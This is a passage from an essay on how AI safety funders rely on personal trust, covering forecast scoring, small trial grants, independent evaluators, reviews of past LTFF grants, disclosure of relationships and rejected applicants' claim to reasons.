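These explanations show what each manager's trust consisted of, but very little in them could later turn out to be false. Knowing that a manager learned a lot from someone in 2019, for example, doesn't tell a reader what that person should have produced by 2021. The fund did arrange for staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, to assess the work of the three independent researchers. But a MIRI researcher had already recommended one of them, so for that grant the reference and the assessment came from the same institute.

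### Forecasts written before the grant

To make trust testable, a grantmaker can write down an event, a date and a probability before making the grant. Open Philanthropy's staff had attached 2,850 such forecasts to grants by March 2022, as Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports. They had marked 743 of them true or false. Prieto graded these with the Brier score, which counts a true outcome as 1 and a false one as 0:

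Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Open Philanthropy's staff got a Brier score of 0.217 on their forecasts, where a perfect forecaster gets 0 and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. They were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events they called 60 percent likely happened about 60 percent of the time. The exception was forecasts above 90 percent, which came true only a little more than half the time, though there were just eight of them. The staff were much less good at telling which events would happen, and their forecasts accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in outcomes. They had written most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes, so a more careful effort might do better.

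Prieto's examples mostly concern hiring, deadlines and other milestones. Two come closer to personal trust. One investigator estimated a 75 percent chance that an expert whom Open Philanthropy trusted would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years, and another estimated an 80 percent chance that the staff would want to renew a grant. Scoring such forecasts shows whether the funder's staff and trusted experts still approve of the grantee, which they could do even if they are wrong. The person who made a forecast usually also scored it.

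A funder could design the forecasts to test directly how knowing a researcher affects its judgment. For example, a grantmaker might support ten researchers, five of them former colleagues and five strangers. Before each grant, the grantmaker would write down the chance that, 18 months later, two reviewers who don't know whose work they are reading will both consider the main result worth building on.

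| Grantee | Forecast | Did both reviewers approve? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague A | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Colleague B | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| Colleague C | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Colleague D | 80% | No | 0.64 |
| Colleague E | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Stranger F | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Stranger G | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Stranger H | 50% | No | 0.25 |
| Stranger I | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |
| Stranger J | 30% | No | 0.09 |

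The errors add up to 2.70, so the Brier score is 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 the grantmaker would have scored by saying 50 percent every time. The score is 0.32 for colleagues and 0.22 for strangers. Three people in each group succeeded, but the grantmaker had given the colleagues an average chance of 82 percent and the strangers 46 percent. This grantmaker seems to overrate colleagues and underrate strangers.

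Ten forecasts are too few to be sure. Even if the forecasts for the colleagues had been exactly right, there would have been a 22 percent chance that three or fewer of the five succeeded. If the grantmaker had made the same mix of forecasts about 20 colleagues and only 12 had succeeded, bad luck would be a much less plausible explanation, because the chance of a result that poor would be less than 2 percent.

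This method has a harder problem in a pre-paradigmatic field, where the reviewers may disagree about what is worth building on. The grantmaker's score then partly reflects skill at guessing the reviewers' tastes. Asking the grantmaker to forecast a more distant and important event instead doesn't help much. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that people often state long-range forecasts too vaguely to be judged, and "this research will matter for the safety of advanced AI" is also vague.

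Even a funder with more measurable goals can struggle to score its forecasts. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, but only 198 of them had results. Staff could not score some of the others on time because they hadn't yet done the analysis needed. Among the 198, when staff thought an event was likely, it happened slightly less often than they predicted.

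GiveWell also posted some of its questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and offered prizes for useful comments. A funder of AI safety could give outsiders only the application and ask them to forecast the same events as the grantmaker. If the outsiders do just as well, knowing the applicant did not improve the grantmaker's forecasts.

### Small grants before larger ones

A funder can also test its trust by making a small first grant, which teaches it most when the applicants are strangers. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The project became MATS, which now trains about 100 people at a time and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The students had little to show at first, and the funder's confidence could grow with their results. Coefficient Giving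 picked this example because it went well, so it does not show how often small first grants succeed.

How much a funder learns from a first grant depends on what it checks at the end. Suppose 40 percent of new grantees are strong researchers. If 90 percent of strong grantees and 60 percent of weak ones deliver what they promised, a grantee who delivers has a 50 percent chance of being strong, so the funder has learned little. If the funder instead asks a skeptical expert to examine the work, and 70 percent of strong grantees but only 20 percent of weak ones pass, a grantee who passes has a 70 percent chance of being strong.

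The first grant also needs to test the ability that later grants will depend on. In 2019 the LTFF gave money for studying machine learning to someone who had used an earlier grant to run a well-received event. Running an event well is good evidence of reliability but little evidence of research ability. The manager who recommended the second grant admitted they didn't know the person very well, and was more comfortable with less checking partly because it was the smallest grant of the round.

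Small grants won't help researchers who lack the connections to get them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has financed since 2019, lets about 40 people approve quick grants from personal budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that winning one of these grants guarantees an applicant a place in SFF's next main round, and that over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. If those 40 people mostly support researchers they know, the main round will rarely consider anyone else, however fair it is.

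BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organization, has spread small grants much more widely. By November 2026 it had made 1,181 "rapid grants" averaging just under $3,000. With grants this small, a funder can afford to misjudge many strangers, as long as someone later checks what they did.

A fund can test its own grantmakers in the same way. *Long-Term Future Fund September 2020 grants* (2020) describes how two new managers, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal, each worked through a trial round before the fund appointed them.

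### References from people with nothing to gain

A former colleague's account of an applicant is most useful when the colleague won't share the grant, take credit for a protégé or compete for the same money. Such people are hard to find in a small field. Those who have left the applicant's organization, or the field, can often speak most freely, although some of them will hold grudges.

Referees should also describe what they saw. One LTFF explanation from 2019 mentions that an academic the managers trusted had a positive impression of the applicant. A reader can't tell whether that impression came from supervising a year of experiments or from one good conversation. A funder can ask the referee for a specific incident, or how the applicant compares with other people the referee has worked with. The comparison is useful because praise from a referee who praises everybody doesn't distinguish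 the applicant from anyone else.

References become much more useful if the funder keeps them and compares them with how the research turned out. If a professor has strongly endorsed 20 people over six years and eight of them did good work, the professor's next strong endorsement should count for much less than one from a colleague who has endorsed ten people, eight of whom did good work. Few referees expect anyone to keep such a record, and they might be more careful if they expected it. The record could supplement the small payments for honesty that worked among business owners in India, because it would also identify referees who are sincere but wrong.

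### Recommenders who judge separately

Averaging several people's scores helps only if the scorers don't influence one another. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* explains that a lead investigator at the LTFF scored each application from −5 to +5, and other managers could then add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold, which was between 2.0 and 2.5 for years and had reached 2.9 by 2023.

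The same people planned a sister fund, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, with a very similar procedure. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* specifies that colleagues read the lead investigator's assessment before they score, so their scores aren't independent. Suppose the lead knows an applicant and gives a 4, while two colleagues would give 2.5 and 1.5 without reading the assessment. The average would be 2.7, and the application would fail. If reading the assessment moves each colleague's score halfway toward 4, the average rises to 3.3 and the application passes because of the lead's opinion, though three people seem to have approved it.

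Colleagues who change their scores after reading the lead's assessment may be right to do so, because the lead may know something important. A fund can find out by having them score each application before and after reading the assessment, and later checking which scores were closer to what happened. This would take a few extra minutes per application.

SFF keeps its evaluators' opinions separate for longer. Twelve temporary recommenders took part in its "S-Process" (short for "Simulation Process") in 2024, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Caleb Parikh's *Closing the LTFF* (2026) describes how the method works at Lightcone Commons, a new fund that has adopted it. Each evaluator ranks the projects, and each funder then decides how much weight to give each evaluator. A funder can therefore back a project that one evaluator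 loves and the rest ignore, which Karnofsky thought committees made too difficult. The separate rankings also leave a record that funders can use years later to see which evaluators were worth following.

Evaluators can work separately and still have learned their opinions from the same people. Lightcone Commons had confirmed 15 evaluators by November 2026. Three of them, Scott Alexander, Zvi Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, are also listed as recommenders in SFF's 2024 announcement or its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Two more, Parikh and Oliver Habryka, managed the LTFF. They may all have excellent judgment, but an applicant whom this group underrates could apply to all three funds and get much the same opinion each time.

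### Grading old grants

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, searched for public information on how the LTFF's early grants from November 2018 and April 2019 had turned out, at least two years after the fund made them.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
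| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48 percent), which received 41 percent of the money, did at least as well as expected. Sempere puts the success rate at 30 to 40 percent, which is closer to the share of money than to the share of grants. Sempere found this rate disappointing at first, but thought it might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk for hits-based giving.

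The true rate could be very different. Sempere left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. The success rate would be 39 percent if those five and the six grants with little information all failed, and 79 percent if they all succeeded. When Sempere followed up on some of the grantees who had seemed to produce nothing, a few turned out to have done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

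The verdicts also depend on what Sempere thought the fund had expected, since the managers had written few forecasts to compare with the results. Sempere called a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, more successful than expected because the average audience for his videos rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. But Sempere added that the grant's value probably depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change, which nobody had measured. Austin had a similar experience grading forecasting projects in *Austin's Scores*. Much of the work was asking whether people had delivered what they promised, and Austin could imagine changing any of the resulting dollar values by a factor of two.

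Sempere's clearest observation about personal trust is that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for seemed to do much better, which favors relying on track record. Sempere did not compare grantees the managers knew with those they didn't. Somebody still could, since the 2019 explanations often show whom the managers knew, but with only about 20 grants the result would be suggestive at best.

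It is also hard to find a grader outside the circle. Ozzie Gooen, who suggested the review, had received a grant in April 2019. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done something similar. He kept most individual verdicts private, partly to avoid hurting people who had taken a reasonable risk and failed. Some of the fund's managers saw the verdicts and found them at least somewhat useful.

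Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate, assessed the LTFF as a whole in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023). It recommended the fund for its strong applicants and good basic process, but wanted more and better records of the reasoning behind grants. By then Asya Bergal, who became chair in 2021, had stopped requiring the fund's managers to publish their reasons, because they were overwhelmed with applications and she thought that making more good grants was worth the loss. She may have been right, but the change left later graders with less to work from.

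### When a fund grows faster than its managers' acquaintance

Bergal stepped down in 2023 and said she thought growth had turned the fund from a lively forum into a "solitary grantmaking machine". In 2020 it received 211 applications and made 34 grants. In the year to March 2023, it received 878 and made 263, worth about $9.1 million. Most managers worked on the fund for three to ten hours a week. Usually only one manager examined an application and Bergal gave it a second look, so the averaged scores no longer provided much of a check.

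In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023), Habryka estimated that the whole fund ran on the equivalent of about 1.5 full-time staff. At 1,800 hours a year each, that comes to about three hours per application. When asked which grants caused the most disagreement, he said the managers had been too busy lately to discuss grants much.

Bergal had no particular reason to think the quality of the grants had fallen, but managers who rarely discuss or revisit their decisions would struggle to notice a decline. A former manager who commented on her account had chosen not to return, partly out of skepticism about moving money "primarily within existing social circles with relatively little supervision".

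The LTFF closed in August 2026. Parikh explained that the managers had better uses for their time and that the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people, so a new team should not inherit the name. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) therefore declined to apply its evaluation of the LTFF to the successor, the Transformative AI Fund. This is consistent, but it means that donors who rely on personal trust have to start again when the people they trust leave.

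The rest of the field now faces the same problem as the LTFF, with far more money at stake. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, guessed in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate AI safety grants. Two months later, Luke Muehlhauser expected Coefficient Giving to move about $1 billion for AI from its main donor that year (lukeprog, 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*). A new grantmaker there would probably move over $30 million in the first year.

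The figures Manifund had collected by November are higher still. The 13 funders it lists expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, up from about $570 million in 2025, though some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. They had about 140 staff for AI safety, including support staff. If Hazell's guess about investigators still holds, each investigator would have to place between $30 million and $60 million a year.

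At that scale, grantmakers could still collectively get to know nearly everyone in the field. In the comments under lukeprog's post, Marcus Abramovitch estimated that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and 50 were grantmakers, or 28 people for each grantmaker. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker thought 1,400 was too low, but the same would be true at twice that number. Grantmakers can't get to know the people who would enter the field if they had money. Coefficient Giving wants to reach those people, since Muehlhauser hopes its staff will spend more time finding founders for organizations that don't exist yet.

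A busy grantmaker can respond by giving larger grants to people they already know, or by accepting a weaker form of trust. Suppose a former colleague's impression of a researcher has a reliability of 0.8, and each retelling multiplies that reliability by 0.8. It falls to 0.64 when the colleague tells a grantmaker, and to 0.51 when the grantmaker tells a donor, yet all three may say that they trust the researcher. Hazell wrote in June 2026 that, as far as he could tell, funders were already investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier.

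Muehlhauser's account suggests that long acquaintance may matter less than its defenders think. He reported that much of Coefficient Giving's success in creating new organizations came from founders outside its immediate networks. He also named four grantmakers his team had hired around the end of their studies who moved a lot of money within 18 months. (Another commenter said all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.) These are an employer's impressions in a recruitment post, but Muehlhauser had no obvious reason to play down his staff's connections.

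### Whether temporary recommenders can do the job

Scott Alexander, a writer who had worked as a recommender for SFF, challenged Muehlhauser on the supposed shortage. SFF hires people who have been in the community for a while and gives them a month or two to direct millions of dollars. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and that if the job is too hard for temporary staff, SFF is doing harm and should stop. He named five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million.

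Muehlhauser answered that an organization can lack money for reasons that a newcomer might not see. It may be trying to depend less on Coefficient Giving, its next project may fall below Coefficient Giving's bar, or his staff may not have had time to look at the organization again. He was happy with many of SFF's choices, but knew private information that counted against some others, and wondered whether recommenders with more time and context would have made them. Most of his new hires would in any case spend their time planning and looking for founders, whereas SFF responds to applications.

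Both could be right. An established organization has a track record, and an intelligent person can learn a lot about it in a month. Someone who has never run anything has no such record, so the private knowledge Muehlhauser describes may matter more. But neither offered evidence about how SFF's grants had turned out compared with Coefficient Giving's. Another commenter, Larks, suggested that Coefficient Giving tell SFF which of Muehlhauser's reasons applied to which applicants. That would help SFF, and if Coefficient Giving wrote its opinions down before SFF decided, somebody could later score them as forecasts.

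SFF has since relied on temporary recommenders even more heavily. In September 2026 its main round recommended 115 grants totaling $63 million, more than the expected $14 million to $28 million. The head of the company that runs the round said the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that the company had not arranged some of the grants the evaluators recommended. These problems seem to have arisen between the evaluators and the company, so they are weak evidence of how well the evaluators judged applicants.

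The round also offers a chance to settle the argument. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, provided $29 million of the round's money and is also backing Lightcone Commons. He is now paying for permanent staff and two sets of part-time evaluators to choose grants in the same field in the same year. In 2028, an outside grader could sample grants from each group and compare similar ones without knowing who chose them.

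### Donors who work at AI companies

Much of the future funding for AI safety research may come from people who have known the field's researchers for years. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported in March 2026 that Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. At the company's valuation then, the pledges were worth about $37.8 billion, enough to fund the field for 20 years at its 2026 level, although much of the money may go to other causes. Many other employees have promised to give.

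Donors who work at Anthropic have an advantage over most philanthropists, because some have worked beside the researchers they might fund and can judge an experiment for themselves. But AI safety organizations are supposed to monitor companies like Anthropic. Karnofsky, who now works there, has noted that many of its employees belong socially to the AI safety community and could become major donors to groups that might review the company's safety claims. An employee may sincerely trust a friend's evaluation group without noticing that they like it partly because it is never very hard on Anthropic.

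Some organizations turn down certain donations rather than rely on the donors' good intentions. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and the Astralis Foundation, a funder, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Such rules protect a reviewer's independence, but they also exclude some of the donors who understand the work best.

New donors could correct the existing funders' mistakes if they judged people for themselves. Many will be too busy, and will ask Coefficient Giving or another adviser whom to support. An applicant may then seem to be trusted by five donors when all five have relied on one grantmaker's judgment.

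## Whether outsiders are owed reasons they can check

An applicant turned down by a grantmaker who relies on personal trust may never find out why. Even if trust leads to good grants, the funder might still be wrong to act on reasons the applicant can't check, and a funder that explains every decision could still choose badly.

What a funder owes outsiders depends partly on whose money it is. Anne Warhover, as head of the Colorado Health Foundation, said of the people of Colorado, "This isn't our money. This is their money." On that view, a foundation has to account for its choices much as a public agency does. But most AI safety money comes from a few living donors, who could have kept it. A researcher they turn down seems to have no more right to an explanation than a company an investor turns down. If private funders owe explanations, the duty has to come from somewhere else, such as the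 plans people make in the hope of a grant, or the power a large funder has over a small field.

### Karnofsky's case for explaining less

Karnofsky at first wanted funders to explain more of their reasoning. Open Philanthropy later recalled that when GiveWell began, its founders wondered why large foundations wrote so little about the thinking behind their grants, a question that became less puzzling with experience. In *Challenges of transparency*, Karnofsky (2014) described how public comments could hurt a grantee's reputation and how much work it took to publish them.

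In his 2016 essay on hits-based giving, he added that explaining grants publicly could make them worse, because staff would anticipate the write-up and avoid anything hard to explain. He gave the example of Open Philanthropy's work on macroeconomic policy, where its views came from years of discussion with experts. He thought other funders neglected the subject partly because it was difficult. A funder that made only grants it could easily explain would therefore end up funding popular areas.

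Open Philanthropy tried to avoid this by separating the decision from the public write-up. Staff made the case for a grant internally, and other staff wrote a public version after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea. Karnofsky promised that readers would learn the main arguments for and against a grant, the premises that mattered most, the process, and how they could reach a confident view of their own. He warned that the write-ups would not always be enough to change the minds of people who didn't already trust Open Philanthropy.

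Open Philanthropy soon began publishing less. That September, *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (Karnofsky, 2016) distinguished sharing what a funder has learned from explaining every decision so that others can criticize it. Karnofsky thought near-complete explanation suited GiveWell, which asks the public to follow its recommendations, but not Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had until then written in depth about most of its grants, but its *Why We Don’t Write in Detail About Every Grant* notes that this stopped being the default. Karnofsky later wrote, in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, that he had gradually come to see fewer benefits and more drawbacks in public discussion, and that he was most surprised by how small the benefits were.

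He was probably right about the downsides for Open Philanthropy. But much of the benefit of an explanation goes to other people, such as rejected applicants and other funders, so a funder that considers only its own benefit will explain too little.

### How having to explain can change a decision

Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022) defends Karnofsky's worry about write-ups on philosophical grounds. It builds on lectures that the philosopher Onora O'Neill gave twenty years earlier. O'Neill argued that people who know their words will become public may shade the truth, for instance by writing bland references. That alone would worry a funder who relies on candid referees.

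Nguyen thinks the damage can go further and affect what experts do. Experts often have reasons that non-experts can't assess. A skilled pediatrician may see at a glance that a baby is ill without being able to set out an argument for it. If the public insists on reasons it can assess for itself, experts can respond in several ways. Suppose a grantmaker has to justify every award to people who understand only publication counts:

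- **Deception:** The grantmaker funds whoever seems best and cites the grantee's publications afterwards.
- **Limitation:** The grantmaker considers only applicants with at least five papers, and uses expert judgment to choose among them.
- **Guidance:** The grantmaker funds the applicant with the most papers.

Under guidance, the grantmaker's expertise no longer affects the choice. Nguyen's example comes from the early years of the National Endowment for the Arts, when members of Congress accused it of mishandling money because the plays it funded had sold too few tickets. The endowment could have replied that the plays were brilliant or daring, but a legislator who can't judge plays can't tell whether such an answer is honest or a cover for helping friends.

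Open Philanthropy separates decisions from publicity. Staff can decide first and leave the explaining to others, so the need to explain a decision publicly does not limit or guide their choices. The separation also makes something like deception easier, even if nobody intends it, because the people who write the public reasons did not make the decisions.

Nguyen's argument works only if the experts have real skill. Grantmakers in a pre-paradigmatic field seldom get the feedback that builds such skill, so some of their unexplained judgments may involve no expertise for secrecy to protect. The outsiders who want reasons also aren't always laypeople. A rejected researcher may know more about the proposed experiment than the grantmaker does, and Nguyen thinks explaining oneself to fellow experts does the least harm. But the closer these experts are to the grantmakers they oversee, the less reason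 the public has to trust their oversight.

Nguyen also concedes that secrecy protects prejudice. Philosophy departments long hired by an intuitive sense of who was good at philosophy, which kept the profession mostly white and male. Simple numbers helped to expose this. Nguyen therefore recommends a leash, but "a long and loose one", with occasional checks rather than constant ones.

### A rejected applicant's case for written criteria

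Jason Green-Lowe thinks no one holds AI safety funders accountable. He led the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, and in June 2025 he published the last post in the series *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He had a strong interest in the matter, since all five funders he criticized (Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the LTFF and SFF) had refused to support the center, which had just run out of money to pay its staff and closed. He also wanted funders to move money from research to political advocacy.

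Green-Lowe checked LinkedIn and official biographies for the AI safety grantmakers at the five funders and found none who had worked as a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. The closest were one person who had spent a decade at a mainstream charity, probably raising money, and three who had worked for a few years at ordinary nonprofits. His count left out staff who worked on other causes, including a Longview employee who had run nuclear security grants for ten years at a traditional foundation, the Carnegie Corporation.

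He argued that this experience matters because grantmakers in AI governance can't easily learn from their results. A funder of malaria programs can see whether malaria declines, but nobody can see whether a policy paper made a catastrophe less likely. A team that starts with poor methods may therefore never discover that they are poor.

Green-Lowe then printed the letters he had received. Open Philanthropy praised the center's policy ideas but had doubts about its "political aptitudes", and didn't think its lobbying record cleared an "especially high bar". Green-Lowe objected that he still didn't know how many meetings with officials, or changes to bills, the funder would have expected for $2 million. Open Philanthropy's letter also left out three of the six considerations it had published for such grants, including the applicant's strategic judgment. Longview wrote only that it knew of more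 promising opportunities than its donors could fund, and the LTFF sent a form letter.

Open Philanthropy's letter is more useful than Green-Lowe acknowledges, because it told him the funder thought his group was better at developing policy than at lobbying. But he had no way to check whether that was true. An SFF recommender gave him even less to check, and admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". Green-Lowe couldn't know whether those people had seen his group's work or only heard about it.

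One LTFF manager had worked at the center until February 2024, and so may have had the best-informed opinion of anyone. According to Green-Lowe, this manager doubted political advocacy in general and the center's results in particular, and offered several times to write down the objections but never did. If the manager was right, personal acquaintance helped the fund avoid a bad grant, but Green-Lowe would still have learned almost nothing from the decision.

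### What a scoring scheme would change

Green-Lowe bases his remedy on five years at HomeBase, which ran yearly competitions for homelessness funding in about 30 counties. Under its written scheme, a program could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever the staff couldn't count, and everyone could see the final totals. He wants AI safety funders to publish weighted criteria and score each application against them. Grantmakers could still overrule the total if they explained why in writing.

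An invented example shows how this would affect personal trust:

| Criterion and maximum points | Former colleague | Stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Has done similar work before (30) | 12 | 24 |
| Plan could answer the question it asks (30) | 18 | 21 |
| Outside expert's opinion of the plan (20) | 12 | 14 |
| First-hand knowledge of how the person works (20) | 18 | 6 |
| Total (100) | 60 | 65 |

The stranger wins by five points. If first-hand knowledge counted twice as much, the colleague would win by 78 to 71. So the decision depends on how much weight first-hand knowledge gets. The grantmaker might not notice this without a written scheme, which also lets an outsider argue that the weight is too high.

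People can sincerely overrate a friend's plan, and three extra points on each of the first two criteria would put the colleague ahead, at 66. Green-Lowe is therefore too optimistic in thinking that grantmakers who wanted to favor someone would have to lie about the criteria, which most of them would hate to do. Formal scoring also didn't make the NIH reviewers in Pier's study agree.

One of the grantmakers who answered Green-Lowe feared that applicants would game the targets, for example by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff if the funder counted meetings. Green-Lowe replied that the funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and that restaurants still wash their dishes when they know inspectors will check them. Inspection works for kitchens because everyone knows what a clean plate looks like. If researchers disagree about quality, a funder that adds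 "quality of research" to its checklist still has no agreed way to judge it.

When Green-Lowe asked whether the LTFF had formal written criteria, a manager doubted that "a single functional fund in the world" did. But Australia's NHMRC does, and it scores applicants by fixed weights. The manager made a better point in saying that the LTFF deliberately chose managers with different principles. If nobody knows the right weights, it makes sense for different people to use different ones. But each manager could publish their own, as Green-Lowe suggested, without making the fund less varied.

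The manager who had worked at the center once proposed comparing projects by "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would count as 100 micro-dooms. The manager later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and that funders mostly had to rely on their best guesses. Green-Lowe thinks even a rough estimate, with honest error bars, would be more useful than a judgment without numbers. But if two projects' estimates could each be wrong by a factor of a thousand, ranking them by the numbers adds very little.

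Green-Lowe's point about feedback also counts against his remedy. If grantmakers can't find out which grants worked, they can't find out which weights are right either. HomeBase could at least measure its results by counting apartments. His remaining argument is that other people can criticize a written weight even when nobody can test it. He was able to criticize Ability Central's weights, for example, only because the foundation had written them down. It gives five times as many points for having people with disabilities in leadership as for showing that a project is needed.

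The cost of grant criteria would be small for a large funder. Green-Lowe estimated that Open Philanthropy could spend $600,000 a year on criteria for AI governance grants, about half a percent of what it gave away in that area.

### Would the trust survive if everyone knew its basis?

An applicant can learn from a funder's criteria what the funder values, but not who the funder's friends are. The philosopher Annette Baier proposed a test that applies to those friendships. *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) discusses trust between people of unequal power, such as a wife and a husband who controls the money. Baier suggested that such trust is morally sound only if it could survive each person's learning what the other relies on.

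Suppose a husband relies on his wife's fear of him. Once she realizes this, she has a reason to look for ways out of his control. If she relies on him not noticing what she does, he will start paying attention as soon as he finds out. But if each relies on the other's love for their children, they can both know this and trust each other as much as before, or more.

Baier called the test tentative and admitted that it covers only two people at a time. That limit makes the test too easy to pass for grants, since a grantmaker and a friend both know they are friends. The harder test is whether donors and other applicants would still trust the funder's judgment if they knew what it was based on.

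Open Philanthropy gave outsiders a chance to check its reasons in March 2017, when it announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety work. In a short section on relationships, Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

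Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two organizations that best fitted its aims, largely because of what its technical advisers thought. It didn't say which advisers it had asked, but it disclosed that two of its advisers worked at OpenAI, so readers could discount the judgment accordingly. It also wrote that existing informal relationships between its staff and OpenAI's would help them communicate. That is a sensible reason for a grant whose main purpose was influence through a board seat, and making it public didn't weaken it.

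Readers still couldn't tell how much the friendships had affected the decision. Open Philanthropy reported visiting OpenAI and talking to other AI labs and safety groups, but said it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate its full thinking on why the grant was so large. Someone other than the grant investigator wrote the announcement, though the investigator and OpenAI's staff reviewed it. So outsiders knew who was close to whom, which is only part of what Baier's test requires. Passing the test wouldn't have made the grant a good one either, since OpenAI could have been a poor choice even if Karnofsky had never met anyone there.

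Five months later, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such relationships and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that some had intruded unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. Open Philanthropy left a few up, including the OpenAI disclosure, because people had already discussed them publicly or because they were important for understanding a grant.

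Investigators still had to tell the people who approved grants about their relationships, so those people could apply Baier's test, but outsiders no longer could. Privacy is a good reason for this, since people shouldn't have to publish a romance because one of them applied for a grant. But outsiders can't tell whether the funder is protecting privacy or fears that applicants would trust it less if they knew about the relationships, which would be a bad reason.

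A funder could publish totals, which would give outsiders something to check while protecting privacy. It might report that 30 of last year's 200 grants went to close friends or former colleagues of the investigator, that an independent reviewer assessed 22 of them, and that the investigator withdrew from the other eight. Open Philanthropy already had its investigators' lists of relationships, so producing the totals would have taken little extra work.

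Baier warned that trust is "a fragile plant", which may not survive an inspection of its roots even if they are healthy. She thought it might be wiser to use her test only where some distrust already exists. Her view resembles Nguyen's advice to check occasionally. It suggests that a funder should open its files when somebody raises a serious complaint, even if it doesn't always keep them open.

### When other funders can't fill the gap

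A donor who supplies 1 percent of a field's money can have odd tastes without doing much harm, because others can fund the people that donor misses. Suppose five funders each have a 40 percent chance of overlooking a strong applicant. If they judge independently, the chance that all five overlook the applicant is about 1 percent (0.4^5). If they all rely on the same adviser, or if one funder has all the money, the chance is 40 percent.

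AI safety lies somewhere between these cases, since Coefficient Giving expected to supply roughly half of the field's money in 2026. The five funders that refused Green-Lowe may therefore have looked at his group separately and found it weak, which would be good evidence that it was, or they may have listened to the same few people. If each had given specific reasons, he and everyone else could have seen which was more likely.

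A large funder's refusals also affect what other funders do. Karnofsky warned that a project without support may lack it for good reasons, so a small donor who hears that Open Philanthropy said no may well say no too. But one of the reasons in its letter to Green-Lowe was unrelated to the quality of his work. Gifts to lobbying organizations get less favorable tax treatment, which made money for them scarce. A donor who knew this would hold the refusal against the group less than one who knew only about the refusal.

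A funder that gives more owes applicants more, even if that may seem unfair, because applicants with nowhere else to go are in the same position whether or not the funder wanted others to join it. Open Philanthropy (2025) told its newsletter readers that its leaders had been making the case for more philanthropic money in AI safety, so it wasn't trying to keep the field to itself. In 2017 it was already reluctant to supply too much of any one organization's budget, and was less comfortable with its share at other AI safety groups than at OpenAI. A large funder can reduce what it owes applicants by paying for evaluators it doesn't control, as Moskovitz has begun to do, provided that the evaluators don't all come from the same circle.

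Until then, it should at least give specific reasons to applicants it has seriously investigated. Explaining every refusal would take too long, and the LTFF cited its volume of applications when it gave Green-Lowe no feedback. But a funder that has spent weeks on an applicant presumably knows why it is rejecting them, and can write the reasons down.

Some reasons are hard to share because they were given in confidence. Suppose a former colleague tells a grantmaker that an applicant once altered data. If the grantmaker repeats this, the colleague may suffer for it, and other people will stop confiding in grantmakers. Baier accepted that some trust properly depends on one side not knowing everything, and confidential references may be such a case. But the accusation could be false. The applicant might lose only one grant if there are ten independent funders, but rejection by a dominant funder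 could end their career.

The grantmaker could tell the applicant that the concern is about honest reporting, without naming the source, and ask for the original data. Someone with no stake in the grant could then examine the data. But if only three people have worked with the applicant, even this much may reveal who raised the concern.
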